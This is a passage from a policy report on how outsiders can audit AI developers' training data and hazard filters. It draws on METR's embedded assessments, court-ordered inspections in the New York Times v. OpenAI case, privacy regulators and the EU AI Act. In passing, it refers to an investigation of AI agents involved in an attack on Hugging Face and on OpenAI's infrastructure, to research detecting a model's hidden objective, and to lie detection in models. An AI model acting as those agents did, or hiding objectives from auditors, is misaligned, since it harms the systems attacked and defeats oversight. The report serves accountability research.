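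According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and addressed seven agreed questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others.

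The team still learned a lot. Its analysis ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own technical report, according to Fortune (2026). METR wrote that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those explained in the report, and praised the company for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

The six days were originally planned as two. OpenAI invited the researchers back once to clarify how it had assembled the datasets it gave them. It invited them back again, and supplied a fuller set, after their second draft noted that the data was incomplete. Incomplete data could be a harder problem for an auditor of training data. The researchers could compare the transcripts with the agents' messages, but a sample of web pages doesn't show which pages the developer left out. The auditor would need to draw the sample, or at least see the code that drew it.

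Even the fuller set contained only about 1,300 transcripts, though each was extremely long. The researchers had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis, and they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. A pretraining corpus is vastly larger, so auditing one under a similar arrangement would depend heavily on the developer for computing power as well as data.

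METR also acknowledges that it felt some pressure because it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This affected its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions.

### Who decides what the public reads

A company that loses its veto can still withhold most of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up rival developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

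The arrangement left METR free to disagree with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms are stricter in places. It can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot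 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's rights to explain the limits on what it can publish "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot.

Companies have a real interest in confidentiality, but critics make a good case for letting outsiders see the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has argued in a personal capacity that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" gets ahead of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies rarely make claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove, so outsiders need to see the evidence and argue over it. METR's experience at Anthropic supports her argument, because much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and readers had to rely on METR's judgement where another expert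 might have disagreed.

A filtering claim is easier to audit in private. An auditor can test, for example, whether a filter removed at least 95% of hazardous documents under a given definition, and readers can use the result without seeing any dangerous text. Readers do need some figures, such as how many documents the auditor searched and how many hazardous ones remained. OpenAI redacted some quantitative details about the size of the Hugging Face transcripts to protect its intellectual property, and a developer might give the same reason for withholding the size of its corpus. The contract should therefore specify, before the work begins, which figures the auditor may publish.

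### Independence and security

METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, and METR took none from Anthropic, though both companies provide free computing. Gyges is not convinced that this makes METR independent. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Social ties seem less damaging to a count of hazardous documents than to a broad judgement about risk, because another team can repeat a count. A company's power to revoke access is a problem for any audit. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting.

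The assessor's own security also limits what a developer can safely share. In February, METR (2026) explained that it sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about a model, and they refer to it by codename. In March, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information and calls both incidents near misses. Keeping the corpus on the developer's premises would avoid much of this risk, and OpenAI's agreements already provide for a secure on-site environment.

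### How much confidence an audit can give

An embedded assessor and a tester who sends questions to a public chatbot may both call their work an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Its many authors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce.

AAL-1 is the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors take less for granted at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they can rule out significant deception by the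 company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

A training-data audit could fall almost anywhere on this scale. Reviewing a developer's description of its filter and its own test results would probably be AAL-1. An auditor who read the code, searched the corpus and interviewed engineers would be closer to AAL-2. Ruling out the possibility that the developer showed the auditor a clean corpus but trained the model on a different one would require something like AAL-4. A useful audit is therefore feasible now if its readers are willing to assume that the developer is honest about which corpus it used.

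Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them stop holding, since AI systems change constantly. A finding about training data can stay valid longer, because the text a model has already learned from does not change. But the finding would not cover later fine-tuning or the next model.

Goyal and colleagues compared the effects of access, queries and computing power on audits of AI models. They built automated auditors, which were small neural networks, and varied how much access each had to the model's internals, how many queries it could send, and the auditor's size. They tested these auditors on thousands of small classifiers and four large language models, looking for combinations that performed equally well. They used "data" to mean the number of queries, and their comparison did not cover access to a training corpus.

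Results were least consistent for language models. In lie detection, some access to a model's hidden layers helped a great deal, and deeper access added little. On kinds of lie absent from the auditor's training, deeper access sometimes did not help, though a larger auditor still did better. These results do not show how much reading the corpus would add. The nearest evidence the paper cites is an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. That is encouraging, but the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the exercise does not show how much the data alone helped. With a corpus containing planted hazardous documents, the same method could compare auditors who see a filter's documentation, its code, or samples of the text it passed.

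### Proposals to require outside assessment

The American arrangements depend on company pledges. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its pilot meets the same commitment. Goyal and colleagues describe growing momentum for legal requirements, including laws in New York City and California and federal bills that would require audits of frontier AI companies. Laws already in force can be narrow. California's SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents", but its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside a test, so the law did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face and probably would not require one if a filter missed a thousand virology papers.

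Supporters of compulsory audits can cite almost every limit described above, since the companies chose the assessors, the questions and the redactions. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body, modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of public companies, to oversee AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. They also want governments to make audits a condition of buying AI systems.

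The case for waiting is that nobody yet agrees on what a good audit of an AI company looks like. Cotra's doubts about the science apply to any law that would set fixed standards now, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Companies might also share less with an auditor they did not choose.

The worry about immature science applies less to filtering, because recall and precision are well understood once someone has defined hazardous data. Lawmakers could leave that definition to a government body with the necessary clearances and still require that recall and precision be measured. They would have to name training data and filter code in the law, because a company could otherwise satisfy a general audit requirement with assessments like the ones now under way.

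## Court-ordered inspection of OpenAI's training data

Embedded assessors see what a company agrees to show them, but copyright plaintiffs can ask a judge for more. Since 2024, authors and newspapers suing OpenAI have sent lawyers and technical experts to search the text used to train ChatGPT. They were looking for the plaintiffs' books and articles, not for weapons material. But few other outsiders have searched a leading developer's closed corpus, and the court files describe in detail how the searches worked and what went wrong.

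### The inspection room

In American civil cases, each side must share relevant evidence with the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. A training corpus is too big and too valuable to hand over in the usual way, so the parties negotiate an inspection protocol and ask a judge to approve it. *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by book authors in California, produced one of the first such protocols in September 2024. OpenAI agreed to put the datasets on a computer with no internet or network access at its San Francisco office (Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data*, 2024), and a magistrate judge had adopted the terms by 1 October (Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery*, 2024). Litigants in other cases have since borrowed the protocol, according to Corporate Counsel's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025), and most such protocols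 resemble the rules that lawyers already used for reading a rival's source code.

The New York Times and a group of papers led by the Daily News agreed to similar terms with OpenAI that week in New York. The *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, requires each inspector to qualify under the case's protective order, which limits who may read confidential evidence, and to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gets the inspectors' names five business days before their first visit. Inspectors must show photo identification, sign in and out, and leave phones, cameras, computers and drives outside. OpenAI may watch them from outside the inspection room, but only to catch copying. It must also provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access.

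Inspectors work on a secured laptop connected to a host computer that holds the data. OpenAI supplies search tools and a guide to the files. Inspectors can ask for other software if they pay for it and deliver it seven days ahead, and OpenAI can't unreasonably refuse. If given notice, OpenAI must also try to keep the data available around the clock so that long searches can finish.

The limits on inspectors' notes would suit a hazard audit well. Inspectors may not copy any training text, but they may write down statistics, such as the number of hits, and name particular files. To request a copy of a passage, they save it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI then has seven business days to produce it or object, and a judge settles any remaining dispute. Secure research centres similarly release only checked results. A hazard auditor would need to be more careful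 with file names, because a reader may be able to find a dangerous paper from its title alone.

Book authors suing Anthropic negotiated a comparable protocol in February 2025 and submitted it to the judge as a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order* (2025).

| Term | New York Times v. OpenAI | Bartz v. Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Training data | Training data and source code |
| Search tools supplied | Tools "sufficient for viewing and searching" | Python and four named packages, with others on reasonable request |
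| Notice for the inspectors' own software | Seven days | Five days |
| Notice of a new inspector's name | Five business days | Three days |
| Time to answer a request for excerpts | Seven business days | Five business days |

The first row matters most for an audit of a filter. OpenAI's protocol defines training data as data "used to train" its relevant models, which excludes everything a filter removed. An inspector could therefore look for hazardous documents that got through, but could not estimate the filter's precision. The protocol doesn't cover filter code either. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the New York court separately let the plaintiffs examine ChatGPT's source code in an offline room. An agreement to audit a filter would have to name both the filter's code and the documents it rejected.

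### Several hundred terabytes

The Times sued in December 2023 and asked for evidence about training data the following February. Its experts first entered the room in October 2024. OpenAI blames the publishers for much of the delay, because it had made the data available in June and offered a protocol that it considers effectively the same as the final one.

By 1 November the publishers had spent 27 person-days there. They wrote in a joint letter to the court that they had already found millions of their works, but had lost many hours to nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They accused OpenAI of refusing some software and shutting down searches that were still running.

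In its half of the letter, OpenAI said it had built a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) to search "several hundred terabytes of unstructured textual data", and had installed hundreds of tools and tens of gigabytes of the publishers' own data on it. OpenAI thought the experts had caused the disruptions by overwhelming the file system with badly formed searches, and noted that the trouble stopped once they managed the machine's resources better. It also complained of requests for geospatial and audio software, and for some programs that didn't exist.

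OpenAI therefore provided the computing, while the publishers paid for their lawyers, experts, travel and software licences. This helps an outsider with little money, but it lets the developer decide how fast the search can go. An auditor would be wise to have the contract specify a minimum amount of computing power and to test the system before the inspection starts.

The publishers wanted to avoid most of this work by having the judge order OpenAI to identify and admit which of their works it had used. OpenAI objected that the publishers had listed nearly 20 million works and were in effect making almost 500 million separate requests. It had offered to run some of the better-defined searches itself, but said they had not supplied the details it needed.

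### The erased search results

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines. The publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, according to SENSI's *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*. That figure covers all their searching, so they probably lost fewer hours of work on the one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the publishers told the court they had "no reason to believe" that OpenAI had erased the data on purpose.

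OpenAI gives a different account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the experts should not have been storing their searches. According to OpenAI, "no actual data was lost" and the experts only needed to run the searches again.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. OpenAI's training data was intact, but the publishers had lost organised results that took time to produce. Who was at fault depends largely on what OpenAI had told the experts about that drive.

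The judge, Ona Wang, does not appear to have ruled on the erasure. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery* (2024) reports that both sides sent her briefs and that, in a separate ruling, she denied OpenAI's request for evidence about the Times's own use of AI. The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. In March 2025 Wang approved a new inspection protocol that the parties in the news cases had agreed on, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang issues Stipulated Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). The court's *Stipulated order regarding protective order* (2025) added a stricter confidentiality level for material that only outside lawyers may see.

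The ban on copying made this accident worse, because inspectors could take out notes and hit counts but not result files containing training text, so any full backup had to stay on OpenAI's equipment. An auditor handling weapons text would face the same problem. The simplest remedy would be for the developer to back up the auditor's workspace daily, keep the backups on site, and change nothing in the workspace without written consent.

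### Whether OpenAI could search its own data

The inspection came about partly because OpenAI's lawyers told the court at a September 2024 hearing that the company did "not currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently" and that a search would take either side a very long time. Wang then ordered the tightly controlled environment that she called a "sandbox".

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalize OpenAI for saying it couldn't search its training data. They allege that OpenAI had already run several searches for their content, some as part of an internal effort named Project Giraffe, and that it handed over its training-data searches nine months after making that statement. They say the full extent of OpenAI's search abilities emerged only in April 2026, when an OpenAI employee testified again because the court had found him unprepared the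 first time. They want OpenAI to pay for the hours their lawyers and experts spent in the sandbox, among other penalties.

These are the publishers' allegations, and the public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind them. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). Wang does not appear to have decided the motion. Robin Feldman, a law professor, called such motions unusual (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI*, 2026). The Times, which is a party to the case, wrote the report that the Inquirer published.

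Even without a ruling, the dispute suggests that auditors should start by asking what searches the developer has already run on the corpus, and with what tools. A developer that claims to have filtered out weapons text can hardly say it is unable to search the corpus, since filtering is a kind of search. It should have scores or logs from the filtering, and an auditor who learned of them only after months of separate work would have wasted most of that time.

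The court has been less patient with OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversation logs, which record the model's output rather than its training data. OpenAI proposed to search the logs itself and hand over the relevant conversations, but Wang rejected this and ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million. A district judge upheld that decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say she also called the first sample "unusable" because OpenAI had redacted so much of it.

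A judge can also read material that one side wants to withhold from the other. In October 2025 Wang privately reviewed 20 documents that OpenAI had withheld or redacted, claiming legal privilege, and rejected most of those claims, as the Class Plaintiffs (2025) noted in a letter about their costs. METR had nobody to appeal to when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. An audit contract could appoint a neutral reader to settle such disputes, though that person would need the right clearance to read text about weapons.

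None of this has settled whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the articles. In November 2026, publishers with claims over 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission (Rijo, 2026, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### xAI's objection to a summary

While OpenAI has let opponents in litigation search its training data under seal, xAI has sued to avoid publishing even a summary of its own. In the suit, filed in December 2025, xAI calls AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). xAI argues, among other things, that the state would be taking its property without compensation and that the law is too vague.

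In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could sue. But xAI had to show that the information it would disclose was a trade secret, and he found its argument too abstract, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. The law firm Jones Walker cautions in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

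xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Supporters of the law had until 22 July to file briefs, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year. Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile published their summaries, as Hattingh points out in a commentary for the research group LawAI. This weakens the claim that any summary destroys a company's secrets, though both companies' summaries give little away.

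The trade-secret argument is weaker against a confidential audit, but it might still apply to the figures the auditor publishes. Debevoise reports that the court in *Tremblay* ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset but sealed its size and technical specifications. A developer could cite that order to oppose an auditor publishing how many documents it had searched.

### Known articles and unknown hazards

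The publishers had a much easier search than a hazard auditor would, because they were looking for their own articles. They had given OpenAI the titles, authors, web addresses and full text. A program can search for long runs of matching words, and a prebuilt index can make the search faster. If two experts disagree about a match, they can compare the passages side by side.

An auditor could do the same with a list of known hazardous papers. The search would be worthwhile because each match would be a document the filter had missed, but it would give only a minimum count. It would not find an unlisted paper, a translation, or a forum post that explained the same method in other words. To find those, the auditor would need a classifier and experts to read samples of what it flagged, and the experts could reasonably disagree about what counts as hazardous.

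The protocol's notice rule required the publishers to give OpenAI their files a week before using them on the inspection copy, which OpenAI had assembled for them. This did no harm because OpenAI already knew which articles they were looking for. But if an auditor handed over a list of test papers a week early, a dishonest developer could delete those papers from the inspection copy. The list would also be dangerous if it leaked. The auditor should be able to load the list on the day of the inspection, under its own control, and wipe it afterwards.

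Wang can order disclosure and punish evasion, which neither AISI nor the embedded assessors can do. But a court acts only when someone sues, and the Times began inspecting the data almost ten months after filing its complaint. OpenAI had released the models in question long before then.

It is also unclear who could sue over a bad weapons filter. A newspaper can point to its own copied articles, but a virology paper that the filter failed to remove may injure nobody until someone uses the model to cause harm. A state might sue a developer for advertising a filter that it never ran, but the state's lawyers would need some reason to suspect the claim was false before a court let them see the data.

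## Data protection authorities and personal data in training sets

A data protection authority enforces the law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and can open an inquiry whenever it has reason to, without waiting for someone to sue. Web text is full of personal data, so several authorities began questioning OpenAI within months of ChatGPT's launch. Regulators in Italy, Canada and Ireland have since obtained many written answers through their investigations, but none has described inspecting a training corpus.

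### The power to demand data

In the EU, Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a data protection authority order a company to hand over any information the authority needs for its work. The authority can also audit the company, obtain access to the personal data itself and, subject to national procedural rules, enter premises to reach the equipment that processes the data. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 54 binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave.

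Britain's regulator has similar powers under the Data Protection Act 2018. It can send a company an assessment notice, which may require it to let inspectors in, show them documents and equipment, let them watch it process data, and make staff available for interview. The company can appeal to a tribunal. The Act also makes it a crime for the regulator's staff to disclose confidential information without lawful authority. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a power to make a company commission a report from an approved expert. This is probably the closest of these powers to a confidential audit of a filter, because the expert could inspect the code and data while the regulator read only the report.

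AISI has no powers comparable to those of data protection authorities. But an Italian inspector can't enter an office in San Francisco without permission, and these powers exist to protect personal data. The names on a virology paper are personal data, but that would hardly entitle a privacy regulator to judge whether the methods section is dangerous. The EU's AI Act, which has its own enforcement office, is a more likely legal basis for that judgment. The privacy cases are useful mainly because they show what happens when a regulator with legal powers asks a developer about its training data.

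### Italy's written questions

Italy's authority, the Garante, was the first to act. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered the company to take several measures, including a public information campaign.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which later heard OpenAI's challenge, described the investigation in its judgment. The Garante asked for information in April and October 2023, and OpenAI answered in writing in May and November. After the Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, OpenAI sent a written defence and attended a hearing. The court mentions no inspection of the training data and no test of a filter.

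The GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it complies, so the Garante could reach a finding about training on missing evidence alone. It found that OpenAI had not proved that it had identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it started. A law on hazardous data could similarly require developers to keep records of their filtering and treat a lack of records as a breach. A regulator could then penalise a developer for an undocumented filter without reading any dangerous text, though it would miss a well-documented filter that didn't work.

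In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis" (quoted in Nairametrics, 2024). The decision also covered OpenAI's failures to report the breach to the Garante, inform people properly, check users' ages and run the campaign ordered in 2023. Besides the fine, the Garante ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

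The Rome court annulled the Garante's decision, including both penalties, on 18 March 2026. It held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland, as other authorities had done with their own OpenAI files. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, but the court disagreed.

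The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes the result as procedural in form but a defeat on the merits in practice. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The Garante lost more than a year and a half of work over the question of which authority was responsible, so an audit law should settle that question, and what happens if the developer moves, before an inquiry starts.

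### Canada's request for access

The most detailed account of such an inquiry is *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The investigation began in May 2023 and covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

OpenAI's lawyers sent long written submissions, including results from its internal tests. The investigators interviewed several employees, some of them at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and obtained a copy of a data-licensing agreement. They also tested ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024, but only as ordinary users. When they asked to examine OpenAI's systems, the company refused, citing "security, confidentiality and operational considerations". The regulators acknowledged that they therefore could not directly assess how well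 OpenAI's measures for removing personal data worked.

The newspapers' experts did get to search OpenAI's training data, but they had a judge behind them.

OpenAI told the regulators that it had removed some kinds of website from its training data, including sites with pirated material, hate speech, erotic content or spam. For GPT-4, it also removed sites designed as directories of personal information. It had not screened out social media or sites aimed at children. The regulators concluded from these answers that the corpus must have contained medical details, political opinions and information about children.

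One can reasonably infer, without searching, that millions of social media posts include some that mention an illness. Hazardous data is far rarer, so an auditor would still have to search for it.

OpenAI said that licensed data made up less than 1% of its pretraining data, which the regulators said they could not verify. It also said that in an internal test, GPT-3.5 blocked 98% of private or sensitive information in its answers and GPT-4 blocked 100%. The regulators noted that they had not corroborated the test.

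### OpenAI's masking tool

After reading the regulators' preliminary findings, OpenAI described a new tool that masks personal information before training. The company said the tool uses context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters, so it can hide a private person's phone number but leave a politician's office number in place. OpenAI said it had used the tool throughout the training of its current ChatGPT models.

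After fine-tuning the tool on a small part of a public benchmark, the company reported recall of 98–99% on the same benchmark, with 3–6% of text wrongly flagged. It also compared the tool's decisions with those of professional annotators on 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts and found "substantial alignment with human judgment".

These figures are hard to apply to a real corpus because the first test used examples similar to some of the tool's training data, and the second used invented chats instead of web pages. Synthetic test documents may also have misled Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Even if OpenAI's recall figure held on real text, filtering a corpus with a billion pieces of personal information would leave 10 to 20 million in place. That might be acceptable for phone numbers, but not for hazardous documents.

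The federal commissioner accepted that the tool, together with OpenAI's other measures, could significantly reduce the privacy risk. The commissioner based this conclusion on what OpenAI had told the regulators, who describe no test of their own. They could have written a few thousand test documents, kept them secret until the test, and watched OpenAI run the tool on them. This would have given them an independent estimate of recall without access to the corpus, although it would not have shown that OpenAI used the same tool in training.

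OpenAI also told the regulators that finding one person's information in its training data was extremely difficult because the data had no index, so each search needed custom-built software and a lot of computing power. But it said that when someone makes a valid removal request, it adds their verified details to a blocklist and filters them out of future training runs. OpenAI could presumably filter out a list of known hazardous papers in the same way.

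### Ireland and the posts that trained Grok

Ireland's authority obtained the fastest result, by going to court. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court over X's use of European users' public posts to train Grok, xAI's family of models, a power it had never used before. X gave an undertaking, and the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced on 4 September that the company had agreed to follow it permanently. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X committed to keep EU users' data out of Grok's training and deleted the data it had already used.

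The judge noted that X had introduced privacy measures months after it started using the posts, and had not extended them to all users at once. She referred to a letter when identifying the model trained on the posts, and said it was "the Grok 1 I think it is". That identification was good enough for an emergency hearing on whether X should stop, but would not be good enough for an audit.

The Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry the following April into whether X had used the posts lawfully. It does not appear to have published a decision, and its announcement gives no details of the evidence it would seek. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry in February, but that one concerns sexualised images made with Grok, not training data.

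Ireland is better placed than Italy or Canada to carry out an inspection, because the company that controls European users' posts is Irish. But those posts are only part of Grok's training data, and the inquiry does not cover the rest. X's undertaking to keep one category of text out of training is also a claim about filtering. The commission has not explained publicly how it checks that claim. It could start with X's records of which posts it passed to xAI, but it would need xAI's training records to be sure that no excluded posts had arrived by another route.

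### Documents a regulator should ask for

On the day the X case ended, the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for guidance on AI models. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Much of it concerns a developer's claim that a model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of anyone extracting personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant. This is hard to prove because, like a claim about weapons filtering, it is a claim that something is absent.

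The board tells authorities to look at how the developer chose its sources, whether it excluded inappropriate ones, and how it filtered the data before training. They should then check that the developer built the model as planned, and the board suggests looking for reports of code reviews and for internal or external audits of the developer's documents. Authorities should also consider how often and how well the developer tested the model, but the board warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. The board presents these items as possible evidence, not as fixed requirements.

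A hazard auditor could use most of this list as a first request for documents. But the board asks whether someone has reviewed the code, and does not suggest that the authority review it. An authority that only followed the list would know what the developer said it did, and perhaps what another reviewer thought of it. Article 58 would let the authority demand the data, but neither the Italian nor the Irish regulator has reported using it to inspect a training corpus. For now, these cases are precedents for questioning a developer but give little guidance on how to inspect the data.

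### Promises, penalties and deletion

Data protection authorities have severe remedies on paper. The EDPB says they may fine a developer, temporarily restrict its processing or order it to erase unlawfully processed data. If erasing part of a dataset is impossible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate.

Canada's regulators settled for much less than they first recommended. They had wanted OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources such as social media and discussion forums, and either to make its models unlearn information collected without consent or to demonstrate why this was impossible. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists neither step among OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI agreed instead to publish a blog post and clearer explanations, warn users before their first chat, improve its data exports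 and test extra protection for the children of public figures. It must also send quarterly reports, with supporting evidence, until it has met these commitments.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner called the OpenAI matter "conditionally resolved". British Columbia and Alberta did not, because they found that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their laws require for scraped data. Quebec also left consent unresolved, along with how long OpenAI keeps data. OpenAI had by then retired both models under investigation.

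X's deletion of European users' data was a stronger remedy and good for privacy, but deletion can destroy the evidence an auditor needs. Someone checking a weapons filter needs the raw data to see what the filter removed, and may need it years after training. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it keeps raw data partly for auditing and stores retired datasets in a locked archive open to only a small group of employees. Quebec's regulator recommended that OpenAI destroy or anonymise personal information once it has served its purpose, unless the company specifically tells users that it is keeping the information as a scientific record. A law requiring audits of training data would have to specify how long developers must keep the raw corpus and the rejected documents. Otherwise, a developer could delete both and cite privacy as the reason.

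## The EU AI Office's power to demand training-data information

The EU's AI Act covers a weapons filter more directly than privacy law does. It requires developers to record how they filtered their training data, and it lets the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, ask for that record and test the model. Developers that refuse or mislead the Office risk large fines. The Office has had these powers since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether they let it search a training corpus.

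The rules apply to "general-purpose AI models", such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform a wide range of tasks. They bind any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company that offers only a chatbot is rarely exempt, because building a model into one's own product normally counts as putting the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

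### What developers must record

*Article 53* of the Act (European Commission's online text) requires a developer to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents. For training data, the developer must describe its type and origin, the number of data points, how they were obtained and selected, "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources. A company that filtered out weapons text therefore has to describe the filter in documentation that the Office can request.

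The description could still lack detail. The annex requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and doesn't mention thresholds, keyword lists, recall or rejected documents. A developer could write one accurate paragraph that would be no use to an auditor. The Commission can fix this without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend the annex unless Parliament or the member states object. It could require developers to report the filter's recall on real documents and how many documents the filter removed.

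Neither the article nor the annex requires anyone to filter weapons material. A developer that never filtered could comply by recording that fact. The Act also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks from models with "systemic risk", meaning very capable models that could seriously harm public health, safety or security across the EU. If a developer lists its filter as one of the ways it reduces those risks, a poor filter could put the developer in breach.

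Article 53 also requires a public summary of training content, but the European Commission's template for it doesn't call for a description of a weapons filter.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to draw up the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. OpenAI's open-weights model may qualify for this exemption, even though filtering matters most for open models. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

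### Requests and evaluations

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. This wording is probably broad enough to cover the filter's code, logs and test results, provided the Commission can connect them to a duty in the Act. It could also let the Office send a developer a list of hazardous papers and ask how many the corpus contains. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines.

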